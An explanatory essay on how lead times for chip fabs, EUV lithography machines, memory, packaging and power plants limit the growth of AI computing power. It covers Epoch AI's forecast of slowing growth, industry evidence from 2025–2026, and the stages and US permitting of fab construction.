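# Lead times for chip factories, lithography machines and power plants as limits on the growth of AI computing power

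## How a lead time limits growth in computing power

Companies train and run AI systems on specialised chips, whose total capacity the industry calls compute. The chips are made in factories that take years to build, and they run in data centres that can each use as much electricity as a city. Chips, factories and data centres all have a lead time, which is the time from the decision or order until they are in use. When demand for compute grows faster than suppliers expected, lead times determine how soon they can supply more.

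In late 2026 the supply of AI chips is behind demand. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told a news conference in June that it could not meet its customers' demand (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). Nvidia designs most of those chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, said in August that shortages would last "at least through the end of fiscal year '28", which for Nvidia means January 2028 (SiliconANGLE).

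### From a silicon wafer to a running data centre

An AI chip starts as a blank wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. Several companies sell these wafers, and Wccftech, a technology news site, sees no risk in their supply comparable to the risk at the next step, which depends almost entirely on TSMC.

That step happens in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, SemiWiki reports. Machines in the fab build up the chips in layers by laying down material, patterning it and etching it away. A lithography machine does the patterning by projecting a stencil of the circuit onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need an EUV machine, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to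 scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, counts about 70 lithography layers on a wafer of TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, 20 of them EUV.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in their own fabs. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's main version, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a chip's logic, the part that calculates, goes through the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The cycle time, which is the time one unit spends in production, is therefore only months, while building the factories takes years.

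Finished chips go onto circuit boards, boards go into racks, and racks go into a building with networking, cooling and power. Shortages of minor parts can cause delays here too, because a company can have the chips but lack other parts it needs to ship a product. Broadcom, which supplies AI chips to Google, has identified optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on its supply, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (December 2026).

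The data centre building is comparatively quick to construct. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives around two years for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and Patel says Amazon has finished data centres in as little as eight months. To get electricity from the public grid, a project joins an interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for a grid operator's permission to connect. A data centre can also use on-site power, which is generated there and never passes through the public grid. Many projects use both. The plan for Abilene was to start on gas generation at the site and add a grid connection later.

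### Why the industry counts compute in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about what Seattle uses on average. A gigawatt of AI compute is the number of AI chips that together draw one gigawatt when running. Power draw is a better measure than a plain count of chips, because chips differ so much between makers and generations. Power also limits how many chips a site can hold, and the owner must arrange it with outsiders well in advance.

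Contracts now state computing capacity in gigawatts. When Nvidia announced in November 2025 that Anthropic would start running on its systems, it described the deal as an initial "1 gigawatt of compute capacity". Outsiders can also estimate a data centre's power capacity, which is far easier than learning how many chips it holds. Epoch AI does this using satellite images, permit documents and company disclosures.

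One of Nvidia's standard racks holds 72 processors, which together draw a little over 100 kilowatts. A gigawatt can therefore power fewer than 10,000 racks, or at most about 700,000 processors, and in practice fewer because cooling also uses some of the power. Patel estimates that a gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion and, for Nvidia's Rubin generation, requires about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 of older 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 of memory.

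Measuring computing power in gigawatts understates how fast it is growing, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. A gigawatt installed in 2026 provides more computing power than one installed in 2023.

### Delay, rate and stock

People discussing bottlenecks often confuse a delay (how long until the first unit arrives), a rate (how many units arrive per year) and a stock (how many units are in service, also called the installed base).

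A shipyard that takes three years to build a ferry and starts a new one every month will deliver its first ferry after three years and another every month after that. This is the same monthly rate it would achieve if each ferry took only a week to build. If the yard starts building two a month instead, deliveries double three years later. The long lead time delays growth without reducing it, provided the yard has room for all the unfinished ferries.

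The stock of EUV lithography machines determines how many chips can be made each year, and those chips add to the stock of computing power. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 2 million EUV passes, where a pass is one exposure of one whole wafer. An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time, so it makes nearly 600,000 passes a year. Roughly three and a half machines can therefore print one gigawatt of chips in a year. Patel put the installed base at 250 to 300 machines in early 2026.

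A jump in lithography machine output increases chipmaking capacity only gradually. In a hypothetical example, chipmakers own 300 machines and the manufacturer adds 50 a year. If it doubles its output to 100, chipmakers have 400 machines at the end of the year instead of 350, which gives them about 14% more capacity to print chips.

A long lead time does not cap growth if buyers order early enough. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked whether a lack of electricity would hold back data centres. Wei replied that he had asked the big cloud companies the same question. They told him that they had begun working on their power supply five or six years earlier, and that chips from TSMC were now the bottleneck. This evidence is second-hand and covers only the largest buyers, and cloud companies that want more chips have an incentive to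 tell TSMC that nothing else is in short supply. Still, if the account is even roughly right, power did not limit these companies, despite a lead time of about five years, because they had planned for it that far ahead.

### Two formulas

A buyer who joins a queue can estimate the wait from the backlog, the orders that a manufacturer has accepted but not yet delivered:

waiting time ≈ backlog ÷ yearly output

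If a turbine maker has 60 turbines on order and builds 20 a year, a new customer will wait about three years, even if each turbine takes only a few months to build. If new orders come in at 30 a year while output stays at 20, the backlog grows by 10 turbines a year and the wait grows by six months a year. This calculation assumes steady output. If the maker raises output to 30 in the second year and 40 in the third, it will deliver the same 60 turbines in two and a quarter years.

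The second formula concerns how far ahead buyers have to think. If demand multiplies by G each year and the lead time is L years, then

orders needed today = G^L × today's demand

With demand that triples every year and a lead time of three years, a company that needs 100 units now must order for a year in which it will need 300, then 900, then 2,700. That is 27 times today's demand. The multiple climbs steeply with both numbers:

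| Yearly growth in demand | Lead time 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| × 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| × 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 243 |

Nvidia reported in November 2026 that its data-centre revenue had risen 110% in a year, which makes G about 2.1. With a three-year lead time, growth at that rate requires orders at roughly nine times today's level. Revenue is an imperfect measure of demand because it changes with prices and, in a shortage, reflects what Nvidia could deliver rather than what customers wanted to buy.

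A long lead time slows growth mainly by discouraging large orders, because errors in forecasting yearly growth compound over the lead time. Suppose a company orders enough for demand to triple each year, but demand only doubles. With a one-year lead time, it ends up with three units for every two it needs. With a three-year lead time, it has 27 for every eight, more than three times what it needs. Overestimating growth therefore costs far more when the lead time is long, so cautious companies order less than the optimistic forecast calls for. If that forecast then comes true, supply falls short for years.

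Nvidia has taken large risks to secure supply. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and reached $279 billion by July, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Some of that rise probably reflects more expensive parts and longer contracts rather than more chips. Patel thinks Nvidia holds most of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity largely because it offered non-cancellable orders well before Google or Amazon did. By his account, TSMC was sold out when Google came back for more and could find perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. He says he pieced this account together from supply-chain data.

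### Critical path and binding constraint

If a house needs four weeks for the foundations, eight for the walls, four for the roof and eight for the interior, and each step must wait for the one before, it takes 24 weeks to build. The windows take 12 weeks to arrive and must be in before the interior work begins. If the builder orders them on the first day, they arrive four weeks before the roof is done, so paying extra for faster delivery would waste money. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets the total time, and only shortening a step on it saves time. In this case, it consists of the foundations, walls, roof and interior. Ready-made walls that go up in two weeks instead of eight would save only four weeks, because the roof would be finished in week 10 but the interior work would have to wait for the windows until week 12.

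A developer building a whole street of these houses cares more about how many are finished each year. If there are enough bricklayers for 20 houses a year, roofers for 15 and electricians for 12, only 12 houses are finished. Electricians are the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits total output at a given moment, so hiring more bricklayers doesn't help. An input can limit total output even if it takes up little of each project's schedule, as wiring might if it takes only a week per house.

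Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the binding constraint on AI chips from packaging, in late 2024 and early 2025, to memory during 2025, and forecasts that advanced logic will become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. The main evidence is that in 2025 four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most advanced logic went into phones, PCs and other products, so a designer short of logic could outbid a phone maker for it, whereas one short of packaging had to wait for TSMC to add capacity.

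The packaging figure is stronger evidence than the memory figure, because Epoch AI compared packaging use with estimated capacity. For memory, it compared purchases with the size of the market, and AI companies would dominate that market even if the memory makers had idle production lines. But all three makers were effectively sold out, which shows that memory was in short supply too. Epoch AI's sequence covers only the parts of a chip. Patel looks at the whole supply chain and puts power and data centres after packaging and before the present shortage of chips.

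### Physical, regulatory and capital causes

Long lead times can have physical, regulatory or capital causes. A cause is physical when the work itself takes time. For example, a wafer's layers must be made in order, and a fab's walls must be built before its machines can be installed. A cause is regulatory when a law or public authority makes the project wait, as with a building permit or a grid operator's approval. A capital cause exists when a company could build more, or sooner, but holds back because it or its investors fear they won't recover their investment.

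On the January 2026 call, Wei said customers now have to start working with TSMC at least two to three years ahead because the manufacturing processes have become so complex. He also said the company was still applying for permits to begin its fourth fab in Arizona. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, and Wei was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, so he had spent three or four months questioning his customers and their customers before going ahead. The industry's past booms and busts give a basis for this worry, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the same risk of later overcapacity for memory.

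The remedy for a long lead time depends on its cause. Better engineering can shorten a physical delay, but it can't make an authority issue a permit faster. If a supplier hasn't expanded because it fears a loss, someone else can take on the risk. Epoch AI notes reports that big customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines to go in them. Many waits have more than one cause, and the buyer and the supplier may see different ones. To a data-centre developer, a three-year wait for a turbine is a physical limit, but the turbine maker may be able to halve the wait by building a second factory and may have decided that the investment is too risky.

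## The argument that longer lead times will slow the growth of AI compute

In 2025 Epoch AI argued in its newsletter that the growth of AI compute would probably slow soon. As an AI company spends more on compute, it comes to depend on things that take longer to build. Since nobody knows how well the spending will pay off, investors expand in steps and wait to see the return on one step before they pay for the next. They therefore wait longer when a step takes longer to build.

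### Why bigger purchases take longer

Epoch AI measures lead time from the planning of a new AI model to its release, and estimates how this time grows as one company invests more in compute. The GPUs in the table are the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
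| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Major upgrade of an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| New fab for the most advanced chips | $300 billion | 4–5 |

A developer that needs a few hundred or a few thousand GPUs can rent them from a cloud company within days. Getting tens of thousands takes longer. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Getting hundreds of thousands often requires a new data centre, which typically takes one to two years to build, although Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days.

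Epoch AI chose lead times towards the low end of the evidence for the largest sites and for power plants. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Meta's Hyperion site, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, is scheduled to take four to five. Epoch AI expected demand from AI companies to remove some of the past obstacles to building power plants, and it noted that developers can work on several buildings of a large site at once.

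For purchases of around $30 billion, chipmakers can meet demand by adding machines to their existing fabs. That takes about two years, including delivery, installation and the time to reach a good yield. For $300 billion, a company might need tens of millions of GPUs or more. TSMC made one to two million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, in 2024, so Epoch AI thought purchases on that scale would require new fabs.

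From the first row to the last, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and lead time rises by four to five years, hence the rule of roughly one extra year per tenfold increase. But the rule depends heavily on the last row. A $30 billion fab upgrade takes no longer than a slow $3 billion data centre. In discussing its own uncertainty, Epoch AI uses eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says four months is plausible.

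The table also ties each lead time to one company's spending, but the need for a new fab depends on total demand from all buyers. TSMC already has fabs under construction when a large order arrives, so the customer may not have to wait the full four or five years. The table omits packaging and memory, which were in the shortest supply in 2025.

### How waiting turns into slower growth

The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A company that wanted a thousand times as much would need at least $10 trillion, and it would lose most of that if it had overestimated the returns. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to expand about tenfold at a time and decide after each step whether to continue.

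In the simplest version of this, a company finishes one tenfold step before it starts the next, and each step takes the full lead time of L years. Then

growth per year = 10^(1/L)

Compute grows by a factor of 3.2 a year with a lead time of two years, 2.2 with three years, 1.8 with four and 1.6 with five. A longer lead time lowers the growth rate here because these investors wait for one project to finish before starting the next. In the shipyard example it only delayed the deliveries, because the shipyard starts new ferries without waiting for the first one to sail.

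OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and this was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times, Epoch AI moves the date to around 2035. An extra year for each tenfold increase would explain less than two years of that delay, because a trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, which is less than two tenfold increases. The rest comes from delays accumulating, since a step that starts late because the previous one finished late also takes longer itself. If OpenAI's next tenfold step takes four years and the one after it proceeds at a five-year pace, the formula gives late 2033, a similar date.

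The forecast covers a company's total compute, and the largest training run can grow faster than that for a while. Epoch AI thought that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold each year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of the total. After that, growth in training compute would slow too, and researchers would have less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

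### Growth since the forecast

So far, the companies to which the argument most directly applies have sped up their spending on compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026, Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

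The next table compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimates for the world and for the largest data centres, and converts doubling times into growth per year.

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute spending | × 2.2 | mid-2024 to mid-2025 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | × 3 | estimate of November 2026 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | × 4 | estimate of November 2026 |
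| New AI computing capacity worldwide | × 6 | 2023 |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | × 2.5 | since 2024 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | × 3.3 | since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | × 2.3 | since mid-2024 |

Worldwide growth in AI compute did slow, from six times a year to two and a half times, but this happened before Epoch AI made its forecast. Epoch AI attributes the high figure for 2023 to the rush for H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

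Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened, and its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for power. This growth is evidence against the claim that larger sites take much longer to build. If they did, each new size record should take longer to arrive than the last.

This evidence against the forecast is weaker than it looks. Two triplings make roughly a tenfold increase, so the rule implies a delay of only about six months for a company that triples its compute, and one year of heavy spending can easily hide that. Much of the capacity that opened in 2026 also came from orders placed in 2024 and 2025, when the projects were smaller. And growth can be steady even while long lead times hold it below what customers would pay for. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a June estimate by Luke Emberson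 and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Whether investors wait

Companies can avoid the wait by ordering the next step before they know how the last one turned out, and the largest ones do. Patel says that much of the $180 billion Google planned to invest in 2026 went on deposits for gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029, on data centres for 2027 and on down payments for electricity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reports that some of the big cloud companies' investment that year paid for future capacity.

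AI developers are also booking computing capacity in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed with Google and Broadcom on about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity starting in 2027, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI told its investors the same month that it had already identified more than 8 gigawatts and planned to reach 30 by 2030, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

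Investors can also learn something about the returns before a new data centre opens, because existing ones earn money every month. Patel says Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose by $4 billion in January 2026 and by $6 billion in February. Investors can infer little from this about what compute will earn at ten times the scale, but it was apparently enough to keep them investing. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) at about $97 billion for 2020 and over $400 billion for 2025, and reports a projection of more than $800 billion for 2026.

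Buyers and suppliers are still sometimes cautious, however. Patel says Anthropic signed for less compute than it could have because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared bankruptcy if revenue grew later than planned. When revenue grew quickly, Anthropic had to look for capacity at short notice from suppliers it would previously have avoided. By then, some AI developers were renting H100s for up to $2.40 an hour on contracts of two to three years, though the chips cost their owners about $1.40 an hour to buy and run. For about four months, Patel says, suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds once it had raised the money.

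I find the waiting premise hard to square with the spending of 2025 and 2026, but it could become true again.

In 2026 the five companies' capital spending is set to exceed the cash their businesses bring in for the first time, so they increasingly depend on leases, joint ventures and private lenders. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned US data centres require investment averaging about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or highway booms took. If investment on that scale makes lenders nervous, they could insist on seeing returns before lending more, and lead times would then slow growth in the way Epoch AI described.

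### Taking capacity from other users

A company can also outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the chips it already makes. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. It adds that much of this stock is still outside the top AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, cites an estimate that a single AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. If no more chips were made, a company with 10% could in principle still grow tenfold, but one with 40% could grow only two and a half times.

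Chip designers can likewise outbid phone and PC makers for fab capacity. How much more they can gain this way depends on how much they already use. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used over 90% of HBM and CoWoS but about 12% of advanced logic in 2025. It calculated supply and use separately.

For logic, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- to 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled the result up because TSMC has about 90% of the world market. This gave 3.2–3.5 million wafers. For packaging, it used published estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity, which gave 580,000–625,000 wafers. For HBM, it used a market size of about $31.6 billion, taken from Micron's statements. Each total covers the months when factories were making parts for chips that shipped in 2025, which for logic was about September 2024 to August 2025.

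Epoch AI estimated how much logic, memory and packaging the four designers used by working out the number of chips from their sales and multiplying by what each chip needs, allowing for defective ones. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, it drew each at random from a plausible range, repeated the calculation many times, and reported the median with an interval that contains 90% of the results.

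The number of chips is uncertain because companies publish revenue, not unit sales. Epoch AI also left out parts that Google and Amazon were holding in stock, so their true use was probably somewhat higher. A later Epoch AI summary gives about 11% for logic, and 80–85% for packaging after TSMC had expanded it. Differences of this size don't affect the contrast, because the logic figure would have to be several times higher to come near the other two.

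With 12% of logic wafers, the four designers could have increased their use about eightfold by taking everyone else's. If their use grew 2.5 times a year, as new computing capacity does, they would reach that limit in a little over two years. Better designs get more computing out of each wafer and TSMC keeps adding capacity, so the limit could come later, though phone makers will not give up all their chips, which would bring it forward.

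Patel said in March 2026 that AI could take no more capacity from phones and PCs, and that Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. The first claim is probably too strong, since he also expects AI to take much more capacity from phones and PCs. His firm forecasts that smartphone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, because memory has become so expensive. The memory in an iPhone used to cost Apple about $50 and would cost around $150 at early-2026 prices.

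Consumer devices still used more than half of all memory at that point. The fall in phone sales will free proportionally less memory, because sales are falling fastest for cheap phones, which contain less of it. A wafer of HBM stores a quarter to a third as much data as a wafer of ordinary memory, so making one phone's worth of HBM displaces three or four phones' worth of ordinary memory.

Epoch AI's 12% is an average over several generations of logic chips, but AI designers have the least room to expand on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which their newest chips use. Apple took most of that process's capacity in 2025 and is now moving to 2 nanometres, which frees a large but one-time block of capacity. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited in the interview, Nvidia alone will have more than 70% of 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. AI designers can follow Apple to 2 nanometres, though a new chip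 design takes more than a year. Patel expects Apple's share of 2-nanometre capacity to drop from a majority in 2026 to about half in 2027, and to fall sharply after that.

Supply could still jump in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in its third fiscal quarter than in its second, and that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. No new fab could have opened that quickly, so the wafers must have come from capacity that TSMC already had or had planned long before. On these figures, AI designers will have little room left to expand in 3-nanometre logic by 2027. They will still have some in memory and 2-nanometre logic, but using it would mean fewer and more expensive phones.

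### How the bottleneck has moved

Patel says the binding constraint on AI compute growth was first CoWoS packaging and then, in 2025, power and data centres. For 2026 and 2027 he names memory and clean rooms, the nearly dust-free halls that house a fab's machines. He expects EUV machines to be the constraint from 2028 or 2029.

The order follows from how quickly suppliers can expand. Packaging chips is far simpler than making them, and capacity estimates used by Epoch AI show TSMC going from 13,000–16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Data centres take a year or two to build, and developers short of grid power have found other ways to generate electricity. Fabs take longer, and the memory makers had built no new ones for several years after prices collapsed. Patel doesn't expect meaningful new space for machines before late 2027 or 2028. To get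 space sooner, Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older types of chip. Once the new fabs are ready, chipmakers will need more EUV machines than ASML can build.

Epoch AI also expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. But its data on chip parts suggest that memory was the main limit in 2025, while Patel says it was power. Both can be right, because companies ran short of different things. Patel says Google had data centres to fill but not enough TPUs, so it filled them with Nvidia's chips.

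Like Epoch AI, Patel argues that growth runs into things that take longer and longer to build, but his argument doesn't depend on investors waiting for returns. He predicts a milder slowdown than Epoch AI does. He thinks EUV machines could allow at most about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, compared with 20 to 30 in 2026. That leaves room for 60–80% annual growth in gigawatts, and faster growth in computing power because chips keep getting more efficient.

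The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that energy will probably not stop compute from growing before the end of the decade, because the US is adding enough power, and connecting enough data centres across regions, to support training runs of about 10 gigawatts. That conclusion is based on the power needed for single training runs. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that developers plan to complete 183 gigawatts of US data centres by 2032, and many of those projects could have to wait for power even if there is enough for the largest runs.

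The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the limits on chip production significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates until 2030, "if investment is sustained". According to the report, a model could by then be trained with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, which means growth of about five times a year over seven years. New computing capacity is growing only about 2.5 times a year, so the largest training run's share of it would have to double each year, or the run would have to last longer.

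## Building a chip factory

Epoch AI and Wei both put the lead time of a new fab at up to five years. Construction takes up only part of that time. The company needs permits and a design before it can start building. Once the building is up, engineers have to install as many as 2,000 machines and get them to make working chips.

### The stages and their durations

A fab needs a large plot with little vibration from earthquakes, roads or railways, which would disturb its machines. By one estimate it uses about five million gallons of water a day, and the most advanced fabs can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Singapore's government shortens the search for a site by keeping plots ready with power and roads. Chipmakers tend to buy more land than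 they need at first so they can build later fabs next to the first one.

Companies seek permits and design the fab at the same time. Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 fabs, says the two together take 14–20 months in the United States and 6–13 months in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The design determines where each machine will stand and which pipes, ducts and cables will serve it. If a company later decides to make a different generation of chip, it may have to redo part of this work.

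Crews then lay the foundations, put up the outer building (the shell) and fit out the clean room. Exyte puts the total time for these steps at 24 months in the United States and 13 in Taiwan. Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz told an industry conference that a large fab takes 30–40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 785,000 cubic yards of concrete, according to Semiconductor Digest. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* describes clean-room modules and utility units assembled off-site, but a company has to plan for these early in the design.

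The production machines, which the industry calls tools, arrive once part of the clean room is ready. One EUV machine fills 40 freight containers. Each tool needs about 50 connections for electricity, water, gases, exhaust and the like, so a fab with 2,000 tools needs about 100,000. Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, marked the arrival of tools with a ceremony in April 2026, and part of the plant began making test wafers around September, according to *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reported that trial runs across the whole fab were due in mid-to-late December. The first test wafers therefore came about five months after the first tools, and the full trial was expected after about eight.

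Engineers then carry out process qualification, showing that the production line consistently makes chips to specification. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that qualifying the lines and increasing output can take up to a year after the tools are installed. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that customers also have to qualify their own designs on the new line.

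The yield ramp, in which the fab raises the share of its chips that work, overlaps with qualification and continues after sales begin. It is slow partly because each wafer spends roughly two months in the fab, judging by Epoch AI's figures. An engineer who changes an early step may therefore wait weeks to learn how it affects the finished chip, and there is time for only about six full rounds in sequence each year. Engineers run many experiments at once and test short sequences of steps separately, but some faults show up only in finished chips.

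| Stage | Duration | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 14–20 months in the US, 6–13 in Taiwan | Ordering tools; detailed design can continue into construction |
| Foundations, shell and clean room | 24 months in the US, 13 in Taiwan | Manufacture of the tools, off-site assembly, training of staff |
| Tool delivery and hook-up | 5 months to first test wafers, 8 to a full trial, at Taylor | Work on unfinished parts of the clean room |
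| Process qualification | up to 12 months, including the start of the ramp | Installation of further tools |
| Yield ramp to full output | 1–2 years, by Wei's estimate | Sales of the first chips |

The critical path normally runs from permits through the foundations, shell and clean room to tool installation and qualification. Making the tools stays off this path if the chipmaker orders them early enough, which is hardest for EUV machines. Planners also leave the delivery of the building's mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems off the path, but delays put it back on. McKinsey found that these systems had arrived late on too many projects, even when companies had ordered them well in advance and suppliers had confirmed the dates.

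### Reconciling the two main datasets

VerWey used an industry database to study about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started. This period includes tool installation and enough qualification to begin production, but not permits, other work before construction, or the rest of the yield ramp.

Exyte starts counting earlier, with permits and design, and gives about 19 months for Taiwan and 38 for the United States. Sources differ on where the count ends. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, on Exyte's website, gives the Taiwanese figure as the time to "handover", when the builder passes the building to the chipmaker. According to Semiconductor Digest, the American figure runs until the fab can start producing wafers.

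| Region | VerWey: days from construction start to production | Exyte: months for permits and design | Exyte: months for construction | Exyte: total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 | – | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 6–13 | 13 | 19 |
| Europe (with the Middle East in the first column) | 690 | 10–18 | 24 | 34 |
| China | 701 | – | – | – |
| Americas (US only for Exyte) | 736 | 14–20 | 24 | 38 |
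| Southeast Asia (Singapore and Malaysia only for Exyte) | 781 | 7–15 | 16 | 23 |

Exyte's totals use the shortest time in each range for permits and design. With the longest times, the totals would be 26 months for Taiwan and 44 for the United States, and the gap between them would be almost the same.

Exyte's figures probably end at handover. Exyte gives 13 months for construction in Taiwan, while VerWey's average from the start of construction to production is over 21 months. The difference of about eight months is roughly what a chipmaker needs to install tools and begin qualification. If Exyte's figure ran to the first production wafers, Taiwanese builders would have to be far faster than in VerWey's data, where the four largest Taiwanese fabs took 731 days on average.

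VerWey's figure of 736 days covers all of the Americas over three decades. In the United States alone, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while Taiwan's rose only from 610 to 642. American factories therefore took less than two months longer than Taiwanese ones in the 1990s, and about nine months longer in the 2010s. Exyte's construction figures differ by 11 months, so the two sources largely agree once the comparison leaves out permits and uses the most recent decade.

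Southeast Asia is the slowest region in VerWey's data but the second fastest in Exyte's. Exyte's figure for the region covers only Singapore and Malaysia and describes recent practice, whereas VerWey averages many kinds of fab over 30 years. VerWey also leaves out extensions to existing fabs, which companies such as TSMC and Samsung often build. A chipmaker that already has land, utilities and trained staff next door would probably need less time than these averages suggest.

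### What American law requires

In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires a company to get a preconstruction permit before it builds a large new source of air pollution, and an operating permit later. State and local authorities issue most environmental permits, including many that federal law requires. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues fewer than 5% of them, but it can comment on states' draft permits. In Arizona, a state agency handles permits for air, water and hazardous waste and also applies the state's own rules, according to *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

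Other authorities may also have to approve a fab. When Samsung applied to expand its fab in Austin, Texas, in 2014, the US Army Corps of Engineers reviewed the material it would put into waterways, while the state's environmental commission and the city did their own reviews. Local land-use rules can also delay a project. Two town boards took so long to rezone a site in Malta, New York, that they delayed its development as a fab.

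In 2017 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology estimated that permitting could take 12–18 months for some large projects, and named Clean Air Act permits as the main obstacle. That range is not an average for fabs, but Exyte's minimum of 14 months for permits and design in the United States falls within it. The EPA later set a goal of deciding on permits within six months.

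A different law, the National Environmental Policy Act, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions. A privately financed fab may therefore not need such a study, but a federal subsidy can make one necessary. In 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act offered $39 billion in subsidies for building, modernising and extending fabs. CSIS expected every subsidised fab to need at least an environmental assessment, and a longer environmental impact statement if the assessment found significant effects. The 1,276 impact statements that agencies filed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average. That average covers federal projects of every kind, so it's a poor forecast for a fab, but it explains why chipmakers worried that accepting a subsidy could delay their projects.

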